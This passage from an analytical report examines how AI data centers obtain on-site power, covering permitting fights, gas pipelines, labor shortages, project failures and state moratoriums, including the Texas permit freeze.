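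Others object to the pace. One opponent told Source NM that "once this thing is built, it's really impossible to undo it". State Environment Department staff noted that estimates of some pollutants had doubled in recent modeling of the fuel cell plant, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). In October, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called FERC's review of the pipeline "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*).

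Opponents also object to Project Jupiter's greenhouse gas emissions. D'Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, reports projected emissions of 10.1 million tons a year, twice Albuquerque's total. Switching to fuel cells cut NOx by more than 90% but reduced carbon dioxide far less, because the cells still run on natural gas.

The companies respond mainly by pointing to economic benefits. Oracle's *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026) cites jobs, public revenue, community investment and US leadership in AI. Acoma, the company that filed the turbine applications, promised thousands of jobs and hundreds of millions of dollars for the county to spend on water, schools and local services, according to News From The States. Acoma also said that residents' power bills would not rise and that the project would meet or exceed applicable requirements.

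These statements address whether the region gains overall, but the commenters mostly ask what one plant will do to their air and water. Answering them requires modeling and enforceable limits, which take time that the developer says it doesn't have. Its lawyer, Jennifer Bradfute, said that starting in November, each month of delay would cost it $325 million, Source NM reported. That is $250 million per gigawatt of IT capacity, well below the $900 million a month that a cloud company with idle chips would lose, but enough to explain why the developer pressed for an early hearing.

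### Nebius in New Jersey and xAI in Mississippi

Nebius also replaced the gas-burning plant planned for its New Jersey campus with 328 MW of Bloom fuel cells under a ten-year contract. Holbrook and colleagues call this an emergency change forced by permitting delays, while Nebius cites faster deployment and easier permits. A gas-burning plant of that size, emitting 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, would emit about 317 tons a year, so it would need better controls or a cap to stay under even the most generous limit.

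Fuel cell projects can still need permits and face local opposition. In Ohio, the utility AEP needed both an air permit and siting approval for 72.9 MW of fuel cells at an Amazon data center, and the City of Hilliard appealed the air permit. Supply is also too limited for many developers to switch to fuel cells at once. Jupiter's order alone exceeds Bloom's planned annual output of 2 GW.

xAI avoided a long wait by choosing its regulator. Putting the Colossus 2 power plant in Mississippi took it outside the authority of the Tennessee county that had permitted the turbines at Colossus 1. Mississippi let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines for up to 12 months as temporary equipment, with no air permit. In March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved the permanent plant.

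Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court. A ruling against xAI would come too late to stop Colossus 2 from opening, but it could prevent other developers from starting the same way. Mississippi relied on a state rule, and the EPA holds that turbines of this size can't use the federal exemption. Developers who want power in 2028 can't safely assume that another state will let them run turbines for a year before issuing a permit.

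### Getting gas to the site

The time needed to build a pipeline varies widely by state. A developer building a line entirely within Texas deals mainly with one state agency, the Railroad Commission, although it still needs easements and federal permits for water crossings. Crusoe applied to build its own line to the Abilene plant. The developer of a campus in Sweetwater, Texas, has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension, a small sum compared with the $5 billion an islanded plant costs per gigawatt of IT capacity. The main risk is that a landowner will refuse to sell an easement, because a company building a purely private line can't force a sale and would have to change the route.

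Pipelines that need FERC's approval take longer. In Louisiana, Energy Transfer is building a 13-mile line to new utility power plants that will serve Meta's Hyperion campus through the grid. It expects 19 months between its federal application and the first gas, even though the line needs no compressors. On that schedule, a developer whose pipeline company applied in January 2027 would get gas in August 2028, leaving four months to start up a plant before the end of the year.

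A nearby pipeline is weak evidence that a project will have fuel. Developers need a firm contract, because a pipeline company can cut off customers with interruptible service when demand is high. The Nexus Hubbard campus has contracted for enough gas to run about 750 MW of engines, roughly a seventh of the 5,230 MW in its pending air permit application. Counting the full proposed capacity of such a campus as future supply would greatly overstate what it can generate with its contracted gas.

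### Skilled labor

Construction workers are scarce everywhere, but power plants account for a modest part of the demand. Holbrook and colleagues find that large combined-cycle plants need about half a construction worker per megawatt at peak. The 1,875 MW Guernsey plant in Ohio, for example, peaked at close to 1,000 workers. The forecast requires 19 to 61 GW of on-site generators in 2028. If these needed as many workers per megawatt as combined-cycle plants and all peaked at once, they would employ about 10,000 to 32,000 people. By comparison, SemiAnalysis expects a shortage of 288,000 workers across data center construction in 2027.

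Electricians are the most likely bottleneck, since engine plants and data centers both need them. They work about 30% of the hours on a data center site, and Holbrook and colleagues expect that share to approach 40% by 2030. Prefabricating equipment in factories cuts licensed electricians' hours on site by about 85%.

A labor shortage would also slow grid-connected data centers, so it would lower the total capacity that developers finish by 2028 more than it would lower the share powered on site.

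### Which projects fail

Well-funded projects usually survive permit and pipeline problems, though they open late. Jupiter was originally scheduled to be operating in the last quarter of 2026, and it still has its tenant. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that local opposition rarely stops large, well-funded projects but often stops speculative ones that need a zoning change. They cite rejected rezonings in Georgia and a withdrawal by the developer Compass in Prince William County, Virginia. Most of those projects had neither equipment on order nor a power agreement.

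Projects more often fail because they lack a customer. Fermi America's Project Matador stalled because it had no tenant, even though it is in Texas, the easiest large state to build a gas plant in. A permit wouldn't solve that problem. Holbrook and colleagues found a proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant in Texas that was authorized in 26 days for a $900 fee, but the authorization doesn't show whether the plant has financing, a gas supply or customers.

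Cleanview's June count included 32.5 GW of on-site plants that had permits but had not started construction, and 1.1 GW under construction. Some developers were still waiting for equipment, but state approval was no longer delaying them.

Long delays can still lead to cancellations. A tenant may be able to leave if the developer misses a contractual date, and a developer paying interest on empty buildings may run out of money first. Jupiter is better protected than most projects because Oracle and OpenAI have already committed so much to it, but a smaller developer might not survive the same year of hearings.

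### Moratoriums and the Texas halt

A moratorium stops many projects at once, including those with tenants, money and equipment, but its effect depends on where it applies. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to pause data center construction, and at least four Indiana counties had passed moratoriums. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that the county moratoriums would not affect 2026 supply because those counties had no data centers. They also noted that Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban in April, had less than 5 MW planned.

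That argument was sound in June but has weakened since. In July, New York halted construction of large data centers for up to a year. Texas, where SemiAnalysis places 18 GW of the 62.2 GW due in 2028, then imposed two restrictions.

Governor Abbott's August pause on new ERCOT connections gave developers another reason to build their own power plants. But by November Texas had also frozen environmental permits for data centers and their on-site plants, according to SemiAnalysis's analysis of the election. Developers without an air permit could then neither connect to the grid nor get permission to generate their own power, which gave an advantage to those who already held permits.

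If all 18 GW slipped into 2029, US additions in 2028 would fall to about 44 GW. With 15 GW of new grid supply, the shortfall would drop from 47 GW to 29 GW. On-site power could still serve about two-thirds of that year's new data centers, so the "well over half" forecast might still hold, but the running total would be up to 18 GW smaller.

The effect of the permit freeze depends mostly on how long it lasts. OpenAI's Shackelford campus was due to start about 11 months after its engines were ordered. So a Texas developer with engines on order and gas at the site could get a permit as late as the end of 2027 and still have some power running by the end of 2028. A developer who needs a new pipeline or hasn't ordered engines would need the permit much sooner.
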